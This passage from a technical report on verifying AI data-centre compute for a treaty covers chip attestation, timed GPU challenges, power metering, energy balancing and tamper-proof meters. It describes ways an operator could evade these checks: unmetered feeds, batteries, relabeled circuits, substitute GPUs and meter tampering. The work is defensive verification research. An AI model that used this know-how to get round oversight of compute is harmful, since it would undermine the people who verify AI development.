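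To close this gap, the server's main processor would have to attest the driver and the rest of the host's software. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks a protected virtual machine on the processor and the NVIDIA GPUs attached to it in one procedure. The service depends on confidential computing, a set of features that keep data encrypted or isolated while a machine works on it. Aarne explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that confidential computing also lets an outsider verify which code is running inside the protected area. An inspectorate could use this to confirm that an approved monitoring program is running.

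However, vendors designed confidential computing to protect a cloud customer's code and data from the company that runs the servers. In an inspection, the operator may be both the customer and that company, and the outside inspectors need to see more of what the chips are doing. According to NVIDIA, the H100's full confidential mode disables all performance counters so that nobody can use them to spy on the customer's work. These probably include the activity counters that would help an inspectorate most.

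The physical protection is also limited. Gu and colleagues note that the designers did not account for attackers who open the chip's package and probe the connections inside, because they considered such attacks highly impractical. The attacks might be more practical for a state that has the chips in its own buildings. Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have already published cheap, practical attacks on confidential-computing hardware.

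Fleet Intelligence, the NVIDIA monitoring service mentioned above, comes closest to combining attestation with telemetry. NVIDIA describes a program on each server that streams power, temperature and utilization to NVIDIA's cloud and obtains signed evidence of the GPU's integrity, which NVIDIA checks once a day or on demand. The signature covers only the integrity evidence. To send telemetry, the program logs in with a token stored on the operator's server. The token identifies the account that sent the numbers but doesn't prove that a GPU produced them. A later version added digitally signed inventory reports, but NVIDIA signs the finished PDF, so the signature shows only that NVIDIA issued it. NVIDIA would sign the report even if it were based on false data from the operator's server.

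As of late 2026, NVIDIA's GPUs signed statements about their identity, firmware and settings, but NVIDIA's documentation does not describe a GPU signing its power or utilization readings. Other vendors do not appear to have gone further. Monfared and colleagues write that commercial GPUs lack trustworthy ways to monitor their use, and Rahman and Tajdari treat the hardware for all three of their guarantees as still to be built.

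### Timed challenges in place of counters

Monfared and colleagues trust neither the host computer nor the GPU, so they don't use the counters. Instead, they send the GPU a puzzle and time the answer. The inspectorate can check the answer, so the operator cannot make one up. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer should arrive late. They built four versions of the puzzle, each loading a different part of the chip.

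The first is a proof of work, the kind of puzzle used in cryptocurrency mining. The GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target, which it can do only by guessing. If it makes R guesses per second and each succeeds with probability p, the average time to a solution is 1/(Rp). Other work that halves the guessing rate doubles the average time. Individual times vary widely, with a standard deviation as large as the average, so the inspectorate must time many puzzles. The uncertainty in the average is about 22% after 20 puzzles and 5% after 400. On a T4, an older and smaller data-center GPU, solving slowed moderately when a language model with 1.1 billion weights was running and more with a 7-billion-weight model.

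A verifiable delay function gives steadier times. The GPU squares a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by a large modulus:

y = g^(2^T) mod N,

where T is the number of squarings. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors cannot shorten the chain. The checker can confirm the result with far less work than the GPU did. Monfared and colleagues ran up to 256 of these chains at once on the T4. The solving times clustered much more tightly than for the proof of work, and they rose when language models competed for the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units.

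A third puzzle loads the tensor cores with matrix multiplications. On an H100, with matrices of 32,768 rows and columns, larger language models caused longer delays. To check a product C = AB without repeating the multiplication, the inspectorate picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. Each test has at least a 50% chance of exposing a wrong product. Monfared and colleagues used five tests, which together miss a wrong product at most 1 time in 32 and take about 1/2,000 of the arithmetic needed to repeat the multiplication. The tests have to tolerate small rounding differences.

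In the fourth measurement, the inspectorate fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that requires reading the data in a scrambled order. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell whether the data had been moved. A 72-billion-weight model did not fit beside the data, so part of the data spilled into main memory and the answer was noticeably late.

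Monfared and colleagues compared the tests' overhead over ten minutes while language models were running. The three computational puzzles ran continuously, raised power consumption and took up memory. The proof of work and the delay function also noticeably slowed the models' output. The memory test ran at random moments, about once a minute on average, and had a negligible effect on power and speed. However, it needs 60 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 commonly has 80, so an honest operator running large models could not spare that much. The test seems most useful for chips that the operator declares idle, because a chip full of random data has little room for a large model.

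These measurements indicate that a chip is busy, but not what it is doing. The competing work in the experiments was mainly language model inference, so the results do not show whether hidden training would cause a different delay from permitted inference. Monfared and colleagues set no formal alarm thresholds and did not measure rates of false alarms or missed violations. They describe the measurements as indicators of use rather than proof.

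Another GPU could also answer in place of the one under test. Small rounding differences can reveal that a different GPU model did the calculation, but they can't distinguish one H100 from another. Monfared and colleagues accept this substitution in their threat model. An inspectorate looking for hidden chips could not, since an operator could answer the challenges with spare H100s while the declared ones did something else. The memory test at least makes this expensive, because each spare chip can stand in for only one declared chip if every chip receives different random data.

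### Trusting the chipmaker

Signed telemetry would avoid many of these limits and, like ordinary telemetry, would give separate readings for every chip without new instruments. Some of the necessary parts exist. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a secure boot that runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and hardware that prevents changes to this firmware until the next reset. Firmware with these protections would be well suited to reading and signing the counters. Baker and colleagues go further and propose that chips sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model, which would reveal more than any external sensor could. Aarne describes today's attestation and confidential computing as a patchwork, and says that agreements cannot rely on them until precise standards exist.

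The main difficulty is that the inspectorate must trust the chipmaker instead of the operator. NVIDIA issues the identity certificates, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. If it signed firmware that understated power, that firmware would still pass attestation. The inspectorate could not easily detect this by reading the code, because most of it is secret. Gu and colleagues could examine the source of only one component, the kernel driver, and even after consulting NVIDIA's patents and talks, they were unsure which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report.

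The chipmaker's home government may be able to compel it to cooperate. Under a treaty between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors at an American data center would depend on an American company's signature to learn what American chips were doing. American inspectors would have the same problem with Chinese chips in China. NVIDIA says that its GPUs contain no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking technology, but a rival government has no obvious way to confirm this. Baker and colleagues suggest that chipmakers could disclose their designs and inspectors could compare these with scans of finished chips, but they list this comparison among the unsolved research problems.

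Even an honest chipmaker can make mistakes. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features mixed at best, and cite several that individual researchers defeated on small budgets. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential-computing and related security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but usually not those in the silicon.

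Chips already in use are a further obstacle. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, so the many A100s still in use lack it. Fleet Intelligence can monitor A100s and H100s, but according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, its attestation works only on Blackwell and newer chips. A firmware update might add signed telemetry to chips that already have an identity key and secure boot, though only the chipmaker could supply it. If the hardware proved inadequate, the operator would have to replace it. Baker and colleagues assume a price of $30,000 per H100. At that price, new chips for the imaginary data center would cost $300 million. Replacing 4 million GPUs, roughly the number of data-center GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing protections may turn out to be good enough, but they also consider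 moving verification into separate devices, which the inspectorate could improve or replace without touching the accelerators.

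## Choosing where to meter, and covering every power feed

An electricity meter is one such device, and it works the same way regardless of who made the chips. How much the inspectorate can learn from it depends on where they install it. A meter on the site supply measures the data center's total electricity use, including the chillers and office lights. A probe on one accelerator's cable measures that accelerator alone, but 10,000 accelerators would need 10,000 probes. Meters measure only the electricity that passes through them, so the inspectorate also has to establish that the machines have no other supply.

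### Four metering points

Counting the instruments requires a floor plan for the imaginary data center. Suppose each server holds eight accelerators, each rack holds four servers, and the racks stand in four equal halls. The site then has 1,250 servers in 313 racks. Suppose also that the site, each hall and each rack have two power feeds, so that work continues if one fails, and that a backup generator connects to the site at one point.

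| Metering point | What the reading combines | Likely reading rate | Meters needed | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site supply | Computing, cooling, offices and losses | Every 15 minutes for billing, about 10 a second for a dedicated meter | 3 | High-voltage work, one feed off at a time |
| Hall feed | About 2,500 accelerators, their servers and network | About 10 a second | 8 | Sensors around large cables or bars in the switchgear |
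| Rack feed | 32 accelerators, their servers and fans | About 10 a second | 626 | Small job, repeated hundreds of times |
| Accelerator cable | One accelerator | 200,000 to 10 million a second | 10,000 | Opening every server |

A small cluster is easier to notice when the meter is closer to it. Sixteen accelerators, with their share of the other equipment, draw about 16 kilowatts. That is 0.16% of the site's load, about 0.6% of a hall's, and half of a rack's.

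The site supply is the easiest place to start, because the utility already has a billing meter there. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), these meters sample voltage and current thousands of times a second, multiply them, and add the result to a running total of energy. For commercial customers they usually store only the energy used in each 15-minute interval, though one model can record a reading every three seconds. Fifteen-minute data is enough for a monthly energy total but far too coarse to show the regular rise and fall in power during a training run. In an agreement between states, the utility may belong to the state under inspection, so the inspectorate would want its own meter beside the utility's.

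In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) expect that an inspectorate will rarely get access to individual GPUs. They think the meters it can retrofit and secure will probably sit at the rack or at the facility's input and take about ten readings a second.

Hall meters leave out most of the cooling plant, and eight of them would cover all the computing in the example. They would also work well for checking a shutdown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime in which hardware that inspectors cannot verify must stay off under continuous monitoring. A hall meter can confirm that the hardware is off without anyone interpreting workloads, because the reading should be close to zero.

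Rack meters show where in a hall the power is going. Because servers usually have redundant power supplies, an electrician can often fit a meter to one feed while the other carries the load. But this approach takes many meters, and operators move and rewire racks. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, faced a similar problem when it searched its network for cannabis growers stealing electricity. According to Parshall, it first planned 30,000 dedicated meters but settled for about 9,000 measurement points, mostly devices it already had. About 1,000 of them were portable meters that it moved from place to place.

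An inspectorate could rotate its rack meters in the same way. Sixty meters would cover both feeds of 30 racks at a time. If the inspectorate chose a new set of racks at random each month, each rack would have about a 70% chance of being chosen at least once in a year. The operator would see the meters arrive and could change what the rack was doing, so rotation is better for finding wiring that does not match the declaration than for catching prohibited work.

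An accelerator may not have its own power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp measured an H200 NVL, a card that plugs into a server and does have one. The 700 W version of the H100, common in large clusters, is a module that shares a board with seven others and receives its power through that board. To meter a single module, the inspectorate would need the manufacturer's help to build a sensor into the board. Even on a card with its own cable, a probe on the cable misses the power supplied through the slot, which can be up to 75 W under the PCI Express standard.

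### Meters, transformers, shunts and coils

A revenue-grade meter is accurate enough for billing. Its accuracy class is the largest error the standard allows under its test conditions, as a percentage of the reading. Parshall lists three classes in the American standard: 0.5%, 0.2% and, since 2015, 0.1%. Meters for large customers are usually in the 0.2% or 0.1% class. At 10 MW, the three classes allow errors of 50, 20 and 10 kW.

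The class covers only the meter. No meter can take thousands of amperes directly, so a current transformer scales the current down first. The transformer is a ring-shaped magnetic core around the cable, with a coil wound on it that carries a small current proportional to the cable's. A 400:5 transformer, for example, delivers 5 amperes when the cable carries 400. A version with a hinged core can clamp around a cable already in service. At high voltage, the meter also needs a voltage transformer.

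These transformers add errors. Parshall studied class 0.5 meters on the campus network of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and puts the rated error of the whole chain, transformers included, at about 1% to 1.5%. At 10 MW that is 100 to 150 kW, so an inspectorate gains little by connecting an excellent meter to ordinary transformers. Transformers are also less accurate when the current is a small fraction of their rating, so one that suits a full hall may measure a nearly idle hall badly.

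An external meter can also use a shunt, the small resistor that GPU cards use to measure their own current. Unlike a current transformer, a shunt can measure steady direct current, but it has to be wired into the circuit, so someone must disconnect the cable to install it.

A Rogowski coil is a flexible loop of wire without a magnetic core. It clamps around a cable like a current transformer, and its output depends on how fast the current is changing. Gargiulo and Kulp used one on a GPU's supply, which is direct current. Neither their probe nor Kimpson's responds to steady current, so neither could distinguish a GPU that draws a constant 600 W from one that draws a constant 60 W, even though at 12 volts the first takes 50 amperes and the second takes 5.

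On direct-current feeds, these probes therefore need a second sensor to measure total energy. This can be a shunt or a Hall-effect clamp, which responds to the strength of the magnetic field around the cable and so registers steady currents too. Mains current alternates at 50 or 60 cycles a second, so a suitable Rogowski coil on a rack or hall feed can measure all of it.

An inspectorate needs to measure voltage and current simultaneously at every metering point where it wants energy totals, because current alone does not determine power. On an alternating supply, part of the current can be out of step with the voltage and deliver no net energy. One of the Caltech meters recorded 1.2 megavolt-amperes, the product of voltage and current, but only about 1.0 MW of real power. An inspectorate that clamped a current sensor on that line and assumed the normal voltage would have overestimated the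 power by nearly a fifth.

### A 0.2% error and a much larger one

With a class 0.2 meter and negligible transformer error, the reading at the imaginary site is uncertain by 20 kW. The site draws 1 kW per accelerator, including each one's share of the servers, network and cooling, so 20 kW is enough for about 20 accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same round figure, equating 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Parshall estimates about 1 kW for an H100 and its share of the server, plus another 30% to 110% for cooling. At that rate, 20 kW would power only 10 to 15 accelerators.

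Measuring for longer does not reduce this uncertainty much. Random noise averages out, but the error limited by the meter's accuracy class is mostly a constant proportion of the reading. A meter that reads 0.2% low in January will probably still read 0.2% low in June. Calibration against a more accurate instrument can correct this error.

Uncertainty about cooling is far larger than the meter's error. Suppose the inspectorate has only the site reading of 10 MW and Parshall's range for cooling. Computing takes 7.7 MW if cooling adds 30% to the computing load, and 4.8 MW if it adds 110%. The difference is 2.9 MW, which is almost 150 times the meter's error and enough for about 2,900 H100s with their servers. The range covers many buildings and climates, and an engineer who had studied this cooling plant could narrow it considerably. But even if the inspectorate knew the site's 3 MW of overhead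 to within 10%, the uncertainty would be 300 kW, or 15 times the meter's error.

Separate meters for computing and cooling remove most of this problem. If the halls draw 8 MW and the cooling plant 2 MW, class 0.2 meters measure them to within 16 kW and 4 kW. The operator can then no longer claim that a megawatt of computing was extra cooling during a hot summer. Eight hall meters and a few on the chillers and pumps would probably improve the power accounting more than the most accurate site meter available.

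Some overhead remains on the computing side, inside the servers. Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of covert compute, do not let the inspectorate subtract a fixed allowance for it. The operator controls the fans, clock speeds and idle states, so it could keep the real overhead below the allowance and use the difference for hidden work. Rack meters do not solve this problem, even though a 0.2% error on a 30 kW rack is only 60 W. Kocher and colleagues found that the unattributed load in a single server varied by about 160 W, so four such servers could together vary by nearly the draw of one accelerator.

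### Balancing the account

Accurate meters are of little use if electricity can reach the chips without passing through them. Over any period, the energy flows across the site's boundary must satisfy

E(grid) + E(generated on site) + E(released from storage) = E(computing) + E(cooling and other uses) + E(losses) + E(put into storage) + E(exported).

The account is complete only if the inspectorate has measured or bounded every term. Suppose that in one hour the grid supplies 9.0 megawatt-hours, a generator 0.8 and the batteries 0.4, for a total of 10.2. The hall meters record 7.8 and the cooling meters 2.0, and the inspectorate estimates that cables and transformers lose 0.2. The site neither charges batteries nor exports power, so these uses and losses total 10.0. The missing 0.2 megawatt-hours could run 200 accelerators for the hour. Measurement error in Class 0.2 meters explains about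 a tenth of the gap, so the rest comes from a bad estimate of the losses or from a load unknown to the inspectorate.

Electricity companies use the same subtraction to look for theft, and Parshall tested it at Caltech. Parshall measured the power entering a campus network through two transformers and subtracted the readings of 12 metered circuits below them. The remainder fluctuated by about 4 to 5 kilowatts, on a network whose buildings drew about 1.7 megawatts. Parshall compares this with a hidden cluster of 16 H100s, which would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling. Switching such a cluster on or off would change the remainder by five to seven times the typical fluctuation. However, the remainder also jumped by 19 to 24 kilowatts about once a day in ordinary operation, so a single jump would be weak evidence of a hidden cluster.

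To make the account balance, Parshall also had to subtract a constant of about 77 kilowatts. Most of it was probably transformer losses, but it would also have included any unmetered load that never changed, so it would have hidden a cluster that ran throughout the measurements. An inspectorate can reduce this problem by calculating the losses from the transformers' specifications or, better, by measuring them while the halls are off.

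The meters' clocks also have to agree. Parshall cites an experiment with data from a small electricity network in Haiti, in which the median error was 0.29% when the readings fell within 30 seconds of one another and 1.18% when they were spread over 15 minutes. On a 10 MW site, the same percentages would be 29 and 118 kilowatts. As with telemetry, poor timing matters little for a monthly total.

### How supplies and loads escape the account

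The simplest gap is a cable from a neighboring building. The inspectorate will notice if the cable feeds metered racks, because the rack meters will record more energy than the site meters. If the racks have no meters, neither set of meters records the energy and the totals still match. Parshall describes the same weakness in utilities' searches. A utility's energy balance reveals only energy that no customer's meter recorded, so it misses a cluster that draws power through a larger customer's meter, as a hidden hall could if a factory next door supplied it and paid the bill.

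On-site generation has a similar effect. At Caltech, generators and solar panels supplied about 0.7 of the 1.7 MW the buildings used, so the meter on the grid connection showed only about 1.0 MW. An inspectorate relying on that meter alone would have missed two-fifths of the consumption. On-site generation is harder to hide than a cable because it needs fuel and an exhaust, or a field of solar panels. Large power producers also leave records. Parshall notes that in the United States they report their generation monthly and grid operators meter their exports.

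Batteries mainly let a site use energy later than it draws it. A backup battery that can run the whole imaginary site for ten minutes holds about 1.7 megawatt-hours, enough to run 100 accelerators, with their overhead, for 17 hours. If the battery was charged through the site meters, they have already counted that energy, and reading the battery's charge at the start and end of the month is enough to keep the monthly total accurate. More energy can go uncounted if the operator can charge batteries elsewhere and bring them in, or can overstate how much energy they lose in charging and discharging. Batteries can also smooth out the power swings that reveal training, even when the energy total is correct.

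Relabeling leaves the total correct but assigns some of it to the wrong use. For example, an operator could connect accelerators to a circuit that its drawings label as a chiller. It is also easy to mislabel a circuit by mistake. In the Caltech test, Parshall was an outside researcher with cooperative hosts, yet he could not explain why one circuit fitted the balance only after he multiplied its reading by 0.58. Without that correction, the balance swung by about 30 kilowatts in either direction. An inspectorate should therefore trace the wiring of unexplained circuits, but not treat every one as cheating.

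### Finding what the meters miss

Inspectors start tracing power feeds from the building's drawings. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that arms control inspectors have well-established ways to check that a building matches its design and that its equipment and connections are as declared. They can then monitor the entrances to confirm that nothing changes. For power, inspectors need to trace every cable, transformer and backup line from the boundary to the racks, ideally during construction, when walls and floors are still open. The paper also describes the difficulty of proving a negative. Finding one metered feed doesn't rule out others, so inspectors have to search exhaustively.

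The inspectorate can test the drawings directly by having the operator open the breakers on a hall's metered feeds and disconnect its batteries. Every machine in the hall should then stop, and any that keeps running has another supply. The test interrupts work, so the inspectorate would probably schedule it hall by hall alongside planned maintenance. It would probably also repeat the test after major rewiring.

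A gentler test is to stop all the declared work and leave the power on. If a hidden cluster on a metered circuit keeps running, the remaining load will be too high for idle machines. If it stops too, the load will fall by more than the declared work can explain. Engineers in the Russian region of Dagestan did something similar to find illegal cryptocurrency miners. Parshall recounts that they cut the internet in two villages without warning, and the load on the grid fell by 3.2 MW, equivalent to about 900 mining machines.

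Such tests depend on how consistently a meter reads, which can be much better than its accuracy class suggests. Two of the Caltech meters, on either side of a transformer, tracked each other to within about 0.02% of the load, although their class allowed errors of 0.5%. A meter that always reads 1% low still shows a 26-kilowatt drop as 25.7 kilowatts. Ordinary changes in load limit these tests more than meter error does, so the inspectorate should ask the operator to hold all other loads steady during the test.

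Thermal surveys can find equipment that is not on any drawing. A hidden rack of 16 accelerators gives off about as much heat as a dozen domestic electric heaters. Parshall reports that Malaysia's national utility uses drones and handheld thermal devices to find electricity theft, and that a Chinese utility team checked a suspect area with infrared thermometers, comparing it line by line with the wiring layout. A thermal camera is less useful inside a data center, where everything is hot, than in a storeroom or an office next door. Inspectors could also measure the heat the cooling water carries away. If it exceeded the metered electricity, some of the power would be coming from an unmetered source, but heat meters are usually too inaccurate to reveal a small cluster.

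People may find more than instruments detect. Parshall cites British figures from 2013, when five electricity suppliers recorded where their leads about theft came from. Meter readers supplied 26% of the leads and data analysis 8%, while another 24% came from tip-offs, the police and other sources. Smart meters have since improved the analysis, but the figures are still a reason to give inspectors time to walk around.

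Parshall also suggests combining meters inside declared data centers with readings from the surrounding grid. An independent meter at the substation would measure the power sent through every cable from there to the site, including any that bypass the site meters. It would not measure power from a generator or a different substation.

### What electricity does not identify

Even a complete account of the energy supplied does not show which accelerators used it. A rack meter gives the same reading whether accelerators 1 to 16 are busy and 17 to 32 idle, or the other way round. A hall meter gives the same reading for 1,000 chips at full power as for 2,000 at half power. The inspectorate needs telemetry, or a probe on each chip, to link consumption to a particular accelerator.

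No power meter at any level can identify the customer, because the same job draws the same power whoever ordered it. Meters are almost as limited in identifying the training data, because two runs with the same model design and settings would have nearly identical power records even if one used public encyclopedias and the other classified weapons research. To tell the runs apart, an inspectorate would have to examine the job records, the code or the data.

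## Sealing, authenticating and maintaining the inspectorate's meter

An electricity meter needs more than inspectorate ownership to be independent. If inspectors visit every three months, the operator's staff are alone with the meter between visits and could move its sensor, change its settings or replace it with a copy. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) uses "authentication" for the whole process of ensuring that an instrument reports real conditions and that an adversary could not have manipulated it or its data. For a meter, this process begins with the design and ends with a final test after inspectors remove it.

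The 1972 template for nuclear safeguards agreements lets the IAEA make independent measurements, check the functioning and calibration of the operator's instruments, and arrange to use its own equipment and seals. An agreement on AI computation would need similar clauses. Without them, an operator could lawfully refuse to let inspectors install a meter.

### Design, manufacture and delivery

Tolk and colleagues want security requirements set from the first concept, because a finished instrument is difficult and sometimes impossible to make more secure. Before the IAEA uses an instrument, the agency's own experts or an outside party look for ways to defeat it, assuming that the adversary is the operator with the host state's support. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) describes running these assessments while a design can still change. Doing so costs more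 and delays deployment, but it gave the agency an improved adhesive seal.

The IAEA also requires validation, which confirms that an instrument meets its design requirements and works safely. The agency validates the combination of components even if each has passed separately. The same rule would suit power metering, because a good meter can give poor results with the wrong current transformers.

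A meter could leave the factory with altered firmware or an extra component. A supplier could alter every unit, or only those it expects to go to a particular site. The inspectorate can guard against targeted changes by buying more meters than it needs and choosing at random which ones to install. It can then take apart some of the uninstalled meters and compare them with the approved design, which should reveal changes to the whole batch.

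The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes a further test for instruments that will run unattended. Technicians feed them simulated signals at headquarters for at least 90 days, about the interval between inspectors' visits, and install only those that run without failing. For a power meter, the test would also record its normal noise and drift to compare with later readings.

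Someone could open or swap the meter on its way to the site. Tolk and colleagues say that equipment must be shipped and stored in a sealed, tamper-indicating enclosure, and that a locked cabinet is usually not enough. If the inspectorate loads a secret signing key onto the meter before shipping, it can have the meter sign a new random number on arrival. A counterfeit without the key would fail this test, but a genuine meter that someone had opened might still pass, so inspectors also need to examine the shipping seals and repeat a few calibration measurements.

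### Installation and calibration

Many installation errors are accidental. Large feeds carry alternating current in three conductors, and the meter adds up the power in each. If an electrician fits one of the three current sensors backward, the meter subtracts that conductor's power, so with equal loads it reports only a third of the true total. The inspectorate can detect the mistake as negative power on one conductor if it receives the three figures separately. Inspectors should watch the installation and photograph every connection so that they can recognize later changes.

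They then compare the meter with a more accurate reference instrument at low, medium and full load. The inspectorate must own the reference instrument, and a laboratory outside the host's control must check it regularly.

An error in the reference carries over into every later reading. Dowdy, Robba and colleagues, in *A New Instrument for the Confirmation of Declared Power Histories*, describe a portable IAEA monitor that counts neutrons leaking through the shield of a nuclear reactor. The count is proportional to the reactor's power, so

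P = P₀ × n / n₀,

where n is the present count rate and n₀ is the rate during a calibration period when the power was P₀. Suppose the operator declared 1,000 MW for that period but ran the reactor at 1,100 MW. Every later result would be about 9% too low. Dowdy and colleagues therefore use a confirmed calibration period. An inspectorate that calibrated its meter against the operator's own switchgear readings would make the mistake they avoid.

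### Enclosures and seals

Tolk and colleagues list the parts that need a tamper-indicating enclosure or conduit (a protective pipe for cables): the sensors, the cables carrying raw signals, the secret keys, and any cabinet that handles data before the instrument signs it. For a hall meter, that covers the current and voltage transformers, the wires from them to the meter, and the meter itself.

Protecting sensor cables is expensive if it is left until after construction. In one nuclear plant, long cables ran from the sensors to the electronics without protective conduit. Installers later had to add several hundred meters of it, with sealed junction boxes along the way because they could pull the cable through only limited lengths. Placing the electronics closer to the sensors would have avoided much of this work, as well as the cost of inspecting all the seals afterward. In a data center,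 the inspectorate could avoid the same problem by putting the meter and its current transformers in one cabinet.

A seal joins the movable parts of an enclosure so that anyone who opens it leaves evidence, but unlike a lock, it isn't meant to keep people out. The IAEA's most common type is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire loop. The agency distributes and checks about 16,000 of these a year, according to *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016). It records unique markings on the inside of each cap, and inspectors bring used caps back to headquarters to compare the markings with the record.

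An electronic seal also records when someone opened it. The model the IAEA describes sends a pulse of light through an optical fiber about eight times a second and logs each opening and closing. Foil-thin wires line its housing. If someone drills through them or opens the housing, the seal erases its keys and can no longer sign messages. A backup battery, which lasts about ten years, lets the seal do this even if the main batteries are dead.

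This timing information matters more for a data center than for most nuclear stores, because inspectors who find a broken seal in a nuclear store can measure the material again, but they can't go back and measure electricity a data center has already used. If inspectors find a cap seal broken after 90 days, they can't tell when it was broken, so they have to doubt all 90 days of readings. The imaginary data center could perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, 78 times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. An electronic seal that reports every night narrows the period in doubt to about a day, in which the data center could perform 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the threshold.

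A seal on the door of the meter's box provides no evidence if someone drills through the side. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes several ways to protect the rest of the box. Anodized aluminum has a surface layer that is hard to restore after a cut. Optical fibers or conductive fabric in the walls can register a hole when it is made. A light sensor can detect an opening in a box that should always be dark, but it needs a protected log because an intruder could close the box again.

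Visual checks are cheap and need no power, but everyday work can scratch or break the surface, and inspectors may be unable to see the back of a cabinet bolted to a wall. Active sensors can cover hidden surfaces but need electricity and cost more. For nuclear material that is difficult to reach, the IAEA often uses two devices that work differently, so that no single trick or fault defeats both. A hall meter could have a cap seal and an electronic seal, or a seal and a camera. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for monitoring AI data centers, likewise requires guards, controlled access and inspection of the wiring, so that seals and signing keys are not the only defense.

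### Signing, sending and checking the data

The operator can intercept readings once they leave the enclosure, so the meter has to sign them before sending them. Each message should contain the reading, the time, the meter's identity and a running message number. If message 5,001 arrives directly after 4,999, the inspectorate knows that message 5,000 is missing and can ask for the copy in the meter's memory.

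Signed messages can travel over ordinary cables. Tolk and colleagues know of at least one installation that sends its data over the host country's network and stores it on the host's computers. The operator could still block the messages, but the inspectorate would notice the interruption.

The meter should also report on its own condition, including its battery, clock, memory and enclosure. The IAEA collects such "state of health" data from its remote instruments every night, so technicians can fix some faults before an instrument fails. Tolk and Zendel warn against sharing this information with the operator, who could exploit a failure. The meter should therefore encrypt its health reports, and a failed meter should look the same from outside as a working one.

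### A monitor on the pipes at Natanz

The IAEA's online enrichment monitor combines many of these protections. It measures uranium gas flowing through pipes in an enrichment plant, where centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fournier explains that a gamma-ray detector measures the uranium-235 in the pipe, while pressure and temperature sensors let the device calculate the total uranium. Dividing the amount of uranium-235 by the total gives the enrichment level. The agency first used the monitor in January 2016, at Natanz in Iran.

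A false value from any of the three sensors would make the result wrong, so the IAEA protects all of them and the connections between them. The components sit in sealed boxes joined by special tubing, and a special paint reveals attempts to tamper. *A Robust Infrastructure Design for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant* describes the monitor during its development, and also describes power and network connections for continuous readings and reports on the monitor's condition. A power meter needs the same kind of protection, because it calculates power from separate voltage and current sensors.

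### Correct signatures on false readings

As with signed chip telemetry, the signature on a meter's reading is valid even if the sensor measured the wrong current. The IAEA faced the same problem with surveillance cameras, which can sign a picture of a false scene placed in front of the lens. It was developing a laser range finder to counter this.

Small changes at a sensor can have large effects. Another IAEA instrument calculates the power of a research reactor from its cooling water:

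P = flow × heat capacity × (outlet temperature − inlet temperature).

Water that flows at 100 kilograms a second and warms by 10 °C absorbs about 4.2 MW of heat. If the outlet sensor reads half a degree too low, the calculated power falls by 5%, and checking the data's signature will not reveal the error.

*Authentication of Nuclear Material Assays Made with In-Plant Instruments* (Hatcher, Hsue and Russo, 1982) distinguishes protecting data from verifying the measurement. It describes four kinds of tampering: disabling an instrument, shifting its calibration by a fixed amount, adding noise, and changing its behavior from moment to moment. The last is the hardest to detect because the instrument can give correct results whenever inspectors test it. These ideas suggest the following countermeasures for a power meter.

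| Interference | Effect on the reading | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced or partly open clamp | Usually too low | Seal the clamp in position around the cable and compare it with a reference meter |
| Current routed around the sensor | Too low by the diverted amount | Enclose the nearby cable and compare hall totals with the site total |
| Outside magnetic field or heat | Errors that may come and go | Shield the sensor, monitor its surroundings and add a second type of sensor |
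| Altered calibration or transformer ratio | Wrong by a steady percentage | Include the settings in signed messages and repeat the calibration |
| Added noise | Small loads become harder to see | Compare the scatter with the 90-day test |
| Meter disabled at a chosen time | A gap | Battery power, health reports and limits on unexplained gaps |
| Error that disappears during tests | Normal test results | Run a second sensor all the time |

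Even a small meter error could help an operator cheat. A hall in the imaginary data center draws 2 MW, so a reading 2% too low would hide 40 kW, enough to run about 40 accelerators with their servers and cooling.

A known test current can expose some of these errors. Suppose the meter reads R = aI + b when the true current is I. A correct meter has a = 1 and b = 0. If the inspectorate passes an extra 5 amperes through the sensor, the reading should rise by 5. A rise of only 4.5 means a is 0.9 and the meter reads 10% low. Hatcher and colleagues describe the same test for weighing nuclear material and point out that it misses a constant error. Here, b cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the other. The inspectorate can find b by reading the meter while the feed is off, and work can continue if the hall's other feed carries the load.

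Neither test detects an error that the operator can switch off in time. For nuclear material, Hatcher and colleagues suggest remeasuring a random sample of the measured items with a method the IAEA controls. Electricity can't be measured again after it is used, so the second measurement has to happen at the same time as the first. An inspector who arrives with a portable clamp meter also alerts the operator, which a second sensor running permanently inside the sealed enclosure would avoid. The two sensors should use different physical principles, because one magnet might disturb two identical sensors in the same way.

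### Repair and removal

Meters will also fail without anyone tampering with them. Hatcher and colleagues think an odd result is more likely to come from an instrument fault or human error than from tampering. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another proposal for AI monitoring, calls for tests to find the typical false alarms and an agreed procedure for disclosing more, step by step, until the cause is clear. The procedure should also cover genuine emergencies, such as a firefighter breaking a seal to reach a burning cabinet.

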